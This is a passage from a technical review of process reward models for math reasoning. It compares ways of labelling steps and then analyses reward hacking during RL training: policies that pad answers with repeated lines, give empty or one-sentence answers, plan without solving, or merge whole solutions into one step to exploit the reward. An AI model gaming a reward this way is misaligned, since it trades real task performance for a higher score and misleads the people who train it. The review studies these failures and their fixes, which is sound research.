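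As a result, some training sets contain hardly any steps labelled wrong. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, examined a public set of 3.17 million steps from problems with images, labelled with 16 completions each. Only 3.57 percent of the steps had no successful completion and so were labelled wrong. The researchers trained one PRM on the quarter of the data with the lowest average success rates, which included many steps marked good after only a few successes in 16. They trained another on a quarter that favoured solutions with both good and bad labels and had a higher average success rate. The second PRM was better, although the two quarters had similar shares of steps labelled wrong. A PRM trained on a tenth of the data, selected for mixed labels and for high success rates among the steps marked good, matched one trained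 on the full set.

### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared labelling methods most directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They first built a Monte Carlo dataset from about 500,000 questions, with six to eight answers per question and eight completions per step. PRMs trained on it were no better than a majority vote at choosing answers, and were worse at locating errors than a PRM trained on PRM800K.

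The group then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of four sets of labels and tested each resulting PRM in two ways. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM picks one of eight solutions to a problem and is scored on whether the final answer is right. In ProcessBench, it has to find the first error in a solution. The last two columns show accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound solutions from Omni-MATH, the ProcessBench subset on which the PRM trained on human labels scored lowest.

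| Step labels | Samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

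The judge and the team's own Monte Carlo procedure labelled the same solutions, so the 6.4-point difference between them on ProcessBench comes from the labels. The comparison with human labels doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because PRM800K also has different problems and solutions.

Monte Carlo labels compared much less well with human labels on harder problems. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' Monte Carlo labels had the best result of the four, 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. On Omni-MATH it scored 19.8 against 44.3, missing most errors and rejecting nearly half of the error-free solutions. We would expect this if the completer often fails after correct steps on hard problems, though Zhang and colleagues did not isolate this cause.

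### Why the two tests rank the labels differently

In the Qwen team's comparison, the PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels ranked first under best-of-8 selection and the one trained on human labels ranked third, but the human-label PRM was well ahead on ProcessBench. Part of the reason is that best-of-8 is scored only on final answers. If a solution reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, a PRM that notices a mistake will mark the solution down and may pick one with a wrong answer, so it can score worse than a PRM that misses both mistakes. The Qwen team manually annotated its policy's solutions and found that a substantial share of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, and that this share grew with problem difficulty.

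ProcessBench includes 521 solutions of this type. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8 percent of them, averaged over the four problem sets, while the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2 percent. Some PRMs' scores seem to depend on little besides the answer. Four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's own, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions.

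The rule for combining step scores also affects how well a PRM ranks solutions. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, multiplying them gives a sensible score for the whole solution. A Monte Carlo score already estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, so multiplying counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Five steps that each leave an 80 percent chance of success would get 0.33, although the chance after the last step is still 0.8. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked better for Monte Carlo PRMs, while products and minimums worked better for the other PRMs. Their main comparison used products for every PRM, and their Monte Carlo labels came first in best-of-8 despite this disadvantage.

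The best-of-8 ranking is weak evidence because only 1.6 points separate the four PRMs, and all of them scored below plain majority voting, which reached 66.2. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a PRM locates errors, the spread is 27.6 points. That skill is also more relevant to step rewards, because each reward goes to a particular step. But neither test involves training a policy. Math-Shepherd's labels did worst here on both tests, yet they had improved Mistral in reinforcement learning by more than an outcome reward model did. Labels that locate errors badly can evidently still be useful for training, at least for a weak policy on fairly easy problems.

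### Keeping only the labels that a judge confirms

Zhang and colleagues recommend *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if its Monte Carlo labels (those estimated from sampled continuations) and a model judge's labels mark the same step as the first error. The filter kept about 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on the filtered solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering barely changed best-of-8 results.

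The team then filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million and trained the PRM that it released. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 in best-of-8, 1.4 points above majority voting. Hard and soft labels worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The team attributes this partly to soft labels giving many correct steps a value below 1.

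In the direct comparison, the filtered data only matched the judge's labels, so much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the judge, and the sampling mainly reduces how much data the PRM needs. Ding and colleagues similarly criticize filtering with a 72-billion-parameter judge for passing that model's ability to find errors on to a smaller PRM. Filtering also keeps a wrong label when the judge overlooks a mistake and the completer repairs it, because both methods then label the step correct.

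### Adjusting the labels for difficulty

Requiring more successful continuations can filter out wrong steps without a judge, but it also rejects correct ones. Requiring at least four out of eight would cut the chance of accepting the wrong step with $q = 0.2$ from 83 to about 6 percent, but it would reject the correct step with $q = 0.1$ more than 99 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose.

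A fixed threshold on the success rate mislabels steps because the rate also depends on how hard the problem is. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the success rate after a step by the success rate from the question alone, and labels the step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. (The paper weights completions by their probability, but the examples here use plain counts.) If the completer solves an easy problem 80 percent of the time from the question but only 20 percent of the time after a wrong step, the ratio is 0.25 and the step counts as wrong. If it solves a hard problem 12 percent of the time from the question and 10 percent of the time after a correct step, the ratio is 0.83 and the step counts as correct.

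Estimating the small success rates in such a ratio takes many completions. Sun and colleagues kept sampling from the bare question until they had at least ten successes, which takes about 100 attempts at a 10 percent success rate. They saved work by searching for the first error instead of testing every step, and report that annotation took 64 percent less work in total than with a sequential search. Trained on 50,000 labelled steps, their PRM chose a correct answer for 57.2 percent of 500 MATH problems, picking from 128 solutions to each by the small model Phi-3-mini. The figure was 56.2 percent with PRM800K and 48.8 percent with Math-Shepherd. The ratio stays close to 1 when the completer nearly always repairs the mistake, so it doesn't help in those cases.

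SCAN combines the same division with two other measures. It takes solutions only from problems on which the completer has high self-confidence. It also softens the labels just before the apparent first error, because completers tend to place errors slightly too late:

$$\hat{y}_t = \begin{cases} \min(c_t / SC,\, 1) & \text{if } t_{\mathrm{err}} - t \le 2 \\ \mathbb{I}(c_t > 0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

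Here $c_t = K/N$ is the fraction of continuations from step $t$ that succeed, $SC$ is the self-confidence, and $t_{\mathrm{err}}$ is the first step with no successful continuation. Suppose the self-confidence is 0.8, steps 4 and 5 have six and two successful continuations out of eight, and step 6 has none. Steps 1 to 3 get the label 1, step 4 gets 0.75/0.8 = 0.94, step 5 gets 0.25/0.8 = 0.31, and step 6 gets 0. If the real mistake was at step 5, the PRM is no longer trained to treat that step as fully correct.

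On ProcessBench, SCAN reduced the share of noisy samples from 51.8 to 29.4 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 56.2 to 19.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A PRM trained on 197,000 SCAN samples scored 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for PRM800K. The 39.2-point gain in the paper's abstract is measured from 19.9, the score of an untrained model prompted to find errors. In a fairer comparison, with the same judge added to both datasets, 100,000 ordinary Monte Carlo samples gave a score of 52.5 and 100,000 SCAN samples gave 60.8. Labelling used 6 percent of the usual inference compute because SCAN samples continuations only for solutions that end incorrectly.

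To achieve that saving, SCAN assumes that every step is correct in the solutions it keeps that reach the right answer, so it cannot catch mistakes inside them, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. The SCAN-trained PRM also struggles with hard problems, accepting only 53 percent of the sound solutions in Omni-MATH, about the same as the Qwen team's unfiltered Monte Carlo PRM.

### Discounting successes that come from a correction

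To handle rescued mistakes, Xie and colleagues use a language model to check whether each successful completion explicitly revises or rejects the step under assessment. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. For example, suppose two of a wrong step's eight completions succeed, and both begin by correcting the step. K then falls from 2 to 0, and the step gets the label "bad".

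With Qwen2.5-7B as completer, this check raised agreement with human labels from 61.0 to 68.2 percent. Using a larger model to do the checking raised it to 71.0 percent, which still left 29 percent of steps with labels that differed from the human ones. The check cannot detect a completion that reaches the right answer without mentioning the mistake, for example because a second error cancels it.

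The method then uses the PRM's own scores to revise its training labels. Where a score differs from a label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label and training starts again. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.1 over three rounds. A correct step labelled 0 because every completion failed could get a new label of 0.85. A 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 30.4 on ProcessBench with the original labels, 44.3 after the correction check and 57.4 after the relabelling. Its accuracy in best-of-8 selection rose from 71.5 to 75.9 percent, about the same as majority voting at 75.8 percent.

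Xie and colleagues present the relabelling as a way to correct good steps marked bad, but their results support this only weakly. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the share of errors located rose from 12.6 to 35.8 percent over the whole procedure, while the share of sound solutions accepted stayed at about 60 percent. On Omni-MATH, the share accepted rose from 54.6 to 61.9 percent. Relabelling also assumes that the PRM is right when it strongly disagrees with a label, so a consistent error in the PRM could spread through the data. The study covers only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and it did not test the PRMs in reinforcement learning because computing power was limited.

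### Treating the successes as a count

Some of the error in Monte Carlo labels is plain chance. If the true success rate is 0.75, sixteen completions will often give anything from 10 to 14 successes, yet ordinary training treats the observed fraction as exact. The group that studied the 3.17 million steps proposed an alternative a few months later. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM to predict a distribution over the success rate:

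$$K \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(N, q), \qquad q \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\kappa,\ (1-\mu)\kappa\big)$$

The mean $\mu$ is the usual step score, and the concentration $\kappa$ indicates how reliable that score is. Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed count K and penalizes the PRM for high concentration where the mean disagrees with the count. The standard deviation of the prediction is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$, so a score of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.2 if $\kappa$ is 3 and 0.05 if $\kappa$ is 63.

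The researchers used this uncertainty to choose among 16 solutions to problems that include images, lowering the score of solutions with many uncertain steps. Across four underlying models, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard PRM trained on the same data. They also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling solutions, which reduced the number of generated tokens by 17 to 34 percent and slightly improved accuracy.

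The method hardly improved the detection of wrong steps, with changes on human-labelled steps ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.2. This is consistent with the method's target, which is still the completer's chance of success. If completers reliably repair a certain kind of mistake, say in 15 of 16 attempts, the PRM will learn to score that mistake highly and with confidence.

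## How does adding up step rewards give the policy something to exploit?

Maximising the return can train the wrong behaviour even if every step score is correct, because the sum of rewards also depends on the number of steps in the answer and the position of each step.

Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to every acceptable step. A solution with five such steps earns 4.5. If the policy then restates a correct line twenty times, the total rises to 22.5. Each score is correct, since every restatement is true. The restatements would not get lower Monte Carlo labels either, because repeating a line hardly changes the completer's chance of reaching the right answer.

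The problem predates language models. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a boat-racing agent that circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. Discounting later rewards would limit the gain from repeating steps. If each reward counted for 10 percent less than the one before it, an endless run of steps worth 0.9 each would add up to no more than 9. But nearly all language-model training leaves rewards undiscounted.

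### Repetition in practice

In October 2024, Gao, Xu and colleagues published an early report of this failure, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics questions. They built their PRM with Math-Shepherd's hard labels and added its step scores to a reward of 5 for a correct final answer. Six extra steps scored at 0.9 each would therefore add 5.4 to the total reward, more than a correct answer would.

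After one pass through the training data, accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9 to 11.2 percent, whereas training on the final-answer reward alone raised it to 30.6 percent. The policy had learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and later wrote steps of one word or an emoji. In one answer, about the tenth term of a sequence, it opened with headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Steps such as "ready" and "nothing" followed, with scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42. The PRM gave the empty steps lower scores than the others, but any score above zero adds to the sum, so writing them still increased the return.

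*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) later found similar behaviour. Under two kinds of step-scoring model, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell and the outputs became repetitive, as measured by recurring word sequences. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that wasted turns in a similar way. It received process rewards for behaviour such as visual inspection and reflection. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell, because it went on calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 over three types of task, barely above the 0.559 it reached with outcome rewards alone.

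### Clipping the scores or taking their differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to bound the return. Let $s_k$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of an answer with $K$ steps. Their *Clip* rule subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and cuts off everything above zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, an acceptable step in the example earns 0, and repeating it twenty times still earns 0. A step with a score of 0.3 earns −0.6. The policy can therefore improve its process reward only by avoiding bad steps.

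Their *Delta* rule replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

When the trainer adds these rewards from step $k$ onward, the intermediate scores cancel and only $s_k$ remains. The process return of the whole answer is therefore the score of its first step, 0.9 in the example, whether the answer has five steps or twenty-five. (The general theory behind such differences comes in a later section.)

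Delta leaves a small incentive to keep writing. At any point in the answer, adding another acceptable step gives a process return of 0.9, while ending the answer gives 0 because the last step gets no process reward. Unlike under plain summation, this advantage does not grow with the number of further steps. Clipping the scores before taking differences removes the advantage, since acceptable steps then score 0.

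The table gives accuracy on MATH for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, first when the model always picks its most likely next token and then when it samples. Every trained version also received the final-answer reward.

| Added process reward | Most likely token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| None | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plain step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
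| Normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse but improved accuracy little over the final-answer reward alone. On six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points when generating the most likely token at each step, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when sampling.

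The normalised scores follow *DeepSeekMath*. Training on them looked harmless after two epochs but had ruined the policy after five. A short trial can therefore make summed step rewards look safe, which may explain some of the encouraging early results.

Two simpler remedies are to subtract a constant penalty for each step and to divide the total reward by the number of steps. Gao and colleagues tested both by inserting repetitions into correct solutions. With enough copies of the last sentence, the padded solution had a higher return than the original under both remedies. If the penalty is 0.2, each repetition of a line that scores 0.9 still adds 0.7 to the return. Dividing by the number of steps turns the sum into an average, which the policy can raise by repeating any step that scores above it.

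Policies exploit averages during training. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that gave 60 percent of the weight to the PRM's verdict on the whole answer and 40 percent to the fraction of steps it judged correct. If one of five steps is wrong, that fraction is 0.8. Splitting the four correct steps into 24 raises it to 0.96 without fixing the mistake. Their policy learned to break simple operations into many sub-steps, and this reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

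### How a wrong step gets a positive return

Summation also misplaces credit within an answer. Take five steps, of which only the third is wrong, and suppose that the PRM scores them correctly:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Summed return | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Summed return minus 1.6 | +1.1 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
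| Return under the minimum rule | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong step has a return of 1.0 because the two good steps after it outweigh its own score. An accurate baseline for each state would correct this. If answers usually earned 2.4 from the third step onward, the wrong step's advantage would be −1.4. PPO uses a second network to provide this baseline, but GRPO and similar methods do not. The third row shows the result of subtracting the average of the five returns, 1.6, at every position. The correct last step then gets a slightly lower advantage than the wrong step because no rewards follow it.

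*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows the same distortion in a real nine-step answer. The first three steps describe a plan, and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. Before any baseline was subtracted, summation gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. All six solution steps got negative advantages, including one that the PRM had scored 0.90. Such updates make the policy more likely to write planning steps and less likely to write solution steps.

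### Judging an answer by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues' remedy, which they call PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. Researchers who use PRMs to choose among finished solutions often score each solution by its worst step, and Cheng and colleagues argue that training should pursue the same goal. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in an answer of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

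$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(s_t, \dots, s_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In the example, the first three steps get −0.6 and the last two get 0. The penalty also covers the steps before the mistake because they led up to it. The steps after the mistake get 0 because they cannot change the minimum.

Existing training code adds rewards up, so Cheng and colleagues transform the scores first and leave the rest of the code alone:

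$$s_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-s_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-s_j/T)}\cdot s_i$$

The fraction is a weight that grows as the score falls, and the temperature $T$ controls how sharply. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the wrong step receives more than 99.99 percent of the weight. The transformed scores are then −0.6 for that step and almost 0 for the others, so their sums match the values given by the minimum rule. Temperatures of 0.01 and 1 did worse, averaging 42.8 on five benchmarks compared with 45.6 at $T = 0.1$.

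Repeating a good line no longer raises the total reward. If all 25 steps of a padded answer score 0.9, each gets a weight of 1/25 and the total is still 0.9. But this method loses some of the detail that process supervision is meant to provide. Two sound steps receive the same −0.6 as the mistake that follows them, much as they would if the reward depended only on the final answer, and correct steps after the mistake get no credit.

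### What PURE achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K, then used it to train three policies on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, sampling eight answers to each. The PRM scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the Qwen team's PRM trained on the same dataset, so poor error detection by the standards of the time does not explain how the policies turned out.

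One setting used only rewards from the PRM, and another rewarded only correct final answers. The third used step scores for all the problems and also checked the final answers for a random tenth of them, about 800. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks under the minimum rule, using each run's best checkpoint.

| Policy | Before training | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Step scores and a tenth of the answers |
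|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on checked answers for every problem. The runs that used the PRM also learned faster, matching the checked-answer run's accuracy on MATH500 in about 30 percent as many training steps.

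The best-known average, 53.3, depends heavily on AMC 2023, a test with only 40 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 82.5 percent on it when trained with the combined reward and 60.0 percent with each of the other two rewards. Without that test, the three trained versions of the model all average between 45.3 and 46.0, but the combined reward still leads by about 2.5 points or more on the other two policies.

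With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the benchmark average was around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Adding the checked answers did not prevent the collapse. Under the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

### Three ways the policies cheated

Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking, the first of which is caused by adding up step rewards. When planning steps receive higher rewards than attempts at a solution, the policy learns to plan instead of solving the problem. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply but never calculated a number.

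In the second kind, the policy put an entire solution into one enormous step. The cause was a baseline that subtracted the average step reward of the other answers once for every step. Suppose each answer in a group has a total of 0.8 under the minimum rule, and the other answers have four steps, which makes the average 0.2 per step. The advantage at the start of the answer is then

- 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 for an answer with one step,
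- 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for an answer with four steps,
- 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 for an answer with eight steps.

The answers are equally good, but the one with the fewest steps gets the largest reward. A policy can exploit this without writing less, because the PRM divides text into steps at blank lines and the policy only has to leave them out. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum answer length, so the number of steps no longer mattered.

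Rahman and colleagues found the same bias with another formula. They divided each step's reward by the number of steps in its answer, then subtracted the mean of all step rewards in the group from each step. Without an added penalty, their policy also put whole solutions into single steps, so trainers can evidently overcorrect for long answers.

In the third kind of hacking, the policy gave empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The PRM scored these highly because its input doesn't show whether more steps follow. The next section covers this weakness.

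### Is summation the main cause?

Cheng and colleagues call summation the main cause of PRM-induced reward hacking, and Pan and colleagues adopt this diagnosis in their survey. The evidence is good for the early collapse, because with the same PRM and policy, the version that summed step rewards failed at step 25 and the version that took their minimum did not.

But the minimum rule only delayed reward hacking. Around training step 270, in the run that relied on step scores alone, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, and the policy ended up giving the empty and irrelevant answers just described. Summation cannot be responsible for these, since the sum and the minimum of a single step's score are the same. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every experiment without checked answers, and concluded that it is inevitable when the PRM is the only source of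 reward. The 49.3 in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the decline.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports an independent test that weakens the claim further. The test used Cheng and colleagues' code and minimum rule with a different PRM, also trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version collapsed after several hundred. The learning rate was twice the one Cheng and colleagues had used for step scores alone, which may have hastened the collapse.

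The learning rate does not explain the rest of their results. When they added checked answers for a tenth of the problems, using the same learning rate as Cheng and colleagues in that setting, all three policies still hacked the reward, one of them earlier than without the checked answers. With a second PRM, trained on the same solutions without their labels, both Qwen2.5-Math policies finished training with no sign of hacking under the same minimum rule, so the choice of PRM determined whether training collapsed under that rule.

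Adding up step rewards is enough to cause reward hacking, but it isn't the only cause. Even when the scores are accurate, a sum rewards padding and gives credit to the wrong steps. Replacing the sum fixes this, but training still pushes the policy toward text that the process reward model (PRM) overrates.

### Penalising repetition directly

The minimum rule stops rewarding repetition but does not penalize it. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and kept answer checking for a tenth of the problems. Up to step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no damage. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive answers reached the right result, and the answer checker rewarded them. Accuracy had collapsed by step 365. With one update per step, the policy learned to repeat itself in only about five updates.

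Cheng and colleagues tried to block this by giving such answers a reward of 0. They detected repetition by measuring how much identical text recurred within an answer. This helped little, because the policy switched to repeating the same meaning with near-synonyms. The PRM could in principle have given this repetition low rewards, but its training data contained no examples of endless repetition.

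A language-model judge is more likely to notice a paraphrase. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for resembling human ones. When the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The paper switched to a measure that also penalises superfluous points, but after longer training the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The judge was then instructed to look for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

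Penalties may be needed even when the trainer doesn't add up step scores. In Rahman and colleagues' most accurate method, each answer gets a single advantage based on the PRM's overall judgment of it. Steps judged correct receive the advantage only if it is positive or zero, and steps judged incorrect receive it only if it is negative. This method reached 44.0 percent accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1 percent when every token received the advantage. But without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy wrote such long solutions that the PRM marked few steps as incorrect, and selecting which steps received the advantage stopped having any effect.

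Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, built a repetition penalty into the reward itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem, which asks for the number of integer solutions to an equation and has the answer 117. A judge checked for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The later ones count for more, so that the policy has a reason to continue after an easy start. The full reward was

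$$r = \max(0,\ r_{\mathrm{base}} - 0.3\,\ell - 0.5\,f)$$

The base reward $r_{\mathrm{base}}$ is 1 for the correct answer, 0.6 for the near miss 118, and otherwise the sum of the rewards for the milestones reached. The term $\ell$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and the reasoning loops, and $f$ is 1 if the answer lacks the required final format. A wrong answer that reaches the first three milestones earns 0.20, and looping reduces this to 0.

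The policy's success rate on the problem rose from 3.9 to 92.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent when only the final answer earned a reward. The penalty may have contributed little to this gain, because each milestone counts once and repeating an early step would have earned nothing even without the penalty. The penalty also does not apply to any answer that ends in 117, however repetitive, and answers of that kind set off the collapse in Cheng and colleagues' run.

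## Which blind spots in a process reward model does a policy learn to exploit?

Every PRM scores some texts wrongly. Its training labels may mark a mistake as correct if a later step repairs it, or its training data may contain nothing like the text it has to score. Such errors can be too rare to matter in ordinary solutions, but reinforcement learning makes them common because it makes high-scoring texts more likely, whether or not they deserve the score.

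How common they become depends on how far the policy is free to move. Many trainers maximise the expected score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from a reference policy $\pi_0$. The policy that does best under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

where $s(y)$ is the PRM's score for the answer $y$. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers announces a solution and then stops. The PRM gives these answers 0.95 and all others 0.50. With $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy writes such an answer 0.9 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the share is 8 percent, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it is 89 percent. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but each update pushes the policy towards it.

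### Why a fixed test can miss the problem

ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection test a PRM on solutions from models that weren't trained against it. In the example, a test set of 1,000 answers would contain about one of the overrated kind, so misjudging it would lower accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight would contain such an answer. The PRM's training data has the same limitation. As the policy changes, its answers look less like the solutions the PRM learned from, and good accuracy on the old solutions is weak evidence of accuracy on the new ones.

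*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares a PRM trained with human step labels to one trained without them. In best-of-8 selection on three mathematics benchmarks, they averaged 60.0 and 60.1 percent respectively, and eight other PRMs fell between 60.0 and 60.8. Yet only the human-labelled PRM made the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapse. The PRM trained without human labels was more robust but not especially good at finding errors, averaging about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM that the Qwen team trained on human labels.

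### Answers that stop after a good opening

A PRM scores each step using only the problem and the text up to that step, so a sound first line gets the same score whether a full solution follows or the answer ends there. If the answer's reward is its lowest step score, stopping early is safer, since further steps can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose each step of an honest attempt at a hard problem has a 90 percent chance of being scored as correct by the PRM, independently of the others. A full ten-step attempt then has a 35 percent chance of passing at every step, compared with 90 percent for an answer that stops after the first step.

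Cheng and colleagues' policies ended up giving empty or irrelevant answers, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports the same outcome with its human-labelled PRM. Around iteration 30, Qwen2.5-7B began to answer with little more than blank lines. The PRM scored such answers at about 0.65, higher than its score for any attempt with a step it rates as doubtful.

Under the PRM trained without labels, the same policy did not fail until about iteration 100, and then it failed in a different way, by writing one correct sentence and stopping. For example, when asked for the constant $c$ in a parabola through two given points, it said only that it would start by using those points, and received a reward of 0.98.

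The researchers then trained a third PRM in the same way as the human-labelled one, but on step labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM, the policy no longer gave empty answers but instead put whole solutions into one long step. This suggests that the exploit a policy finds depends more on the pattern of labels than on the training method. However, the experiment used only one policy and does not identify which feature of the human labels led to empty answers.

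### How two PRMs score edited solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of PRM, first on edited solutions and then as the only reward in training. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimates the chance of success, so they scored each solution by its last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which the Qwen team released after consensus filtering, is designed to find the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

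For the first test, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o alter solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. They used automatic checks to confirm that each edit had the intended effect, and inspected by hand the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. The table shows the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first four edits keep the logic intact, and the team classes the other four as breaking it.

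| Edit | Example | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Compute the sum" becomes "add the numbers together" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | A division by 4 with a longer explanation | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | The same formula with a shorter introduction | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | The result comes before the reason | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | A solution about a walk to work, under a question about ropes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
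| Changed numbers | The walk is now 8 miles, but the solution still uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption | "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | The PRM receives only the solution | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in style had almost no effect on either PRM's scores, as should be the case. Changed numbers and invented assumptions had a large effect on the Qwen PRM's scores and a much smaller one on the Skywork PRM's. When a solution contained an invented assumption, the Qwen PRM's score usually either fell by about 1 or barely changed. The average change of −0.78 is consistent with roughly one in five of these solutions keeping its score.

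Not every small change in the lower half of the table is a failure. Removing the question leaves the solution just as sound, although the PRM can no longer check it against the question. Some invented assumptions may not affect the calculation either.

For mismatched questions, the paper's discussion contradicts its summary statistics. According to the discussion, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises the mismatch, with the distribution of score changes peaking at a drop of about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly fails to detect it. But in the summary statistics, the Qwen PRM has the larger average drop. The Skywork PRM's average change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which means at most 15 percent of solutions can have lost 0.8 or more. One of the two accounts must be wrong, so the results for this edit can't support a conclusion about either PRM.

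### What happened when a policy trained against them

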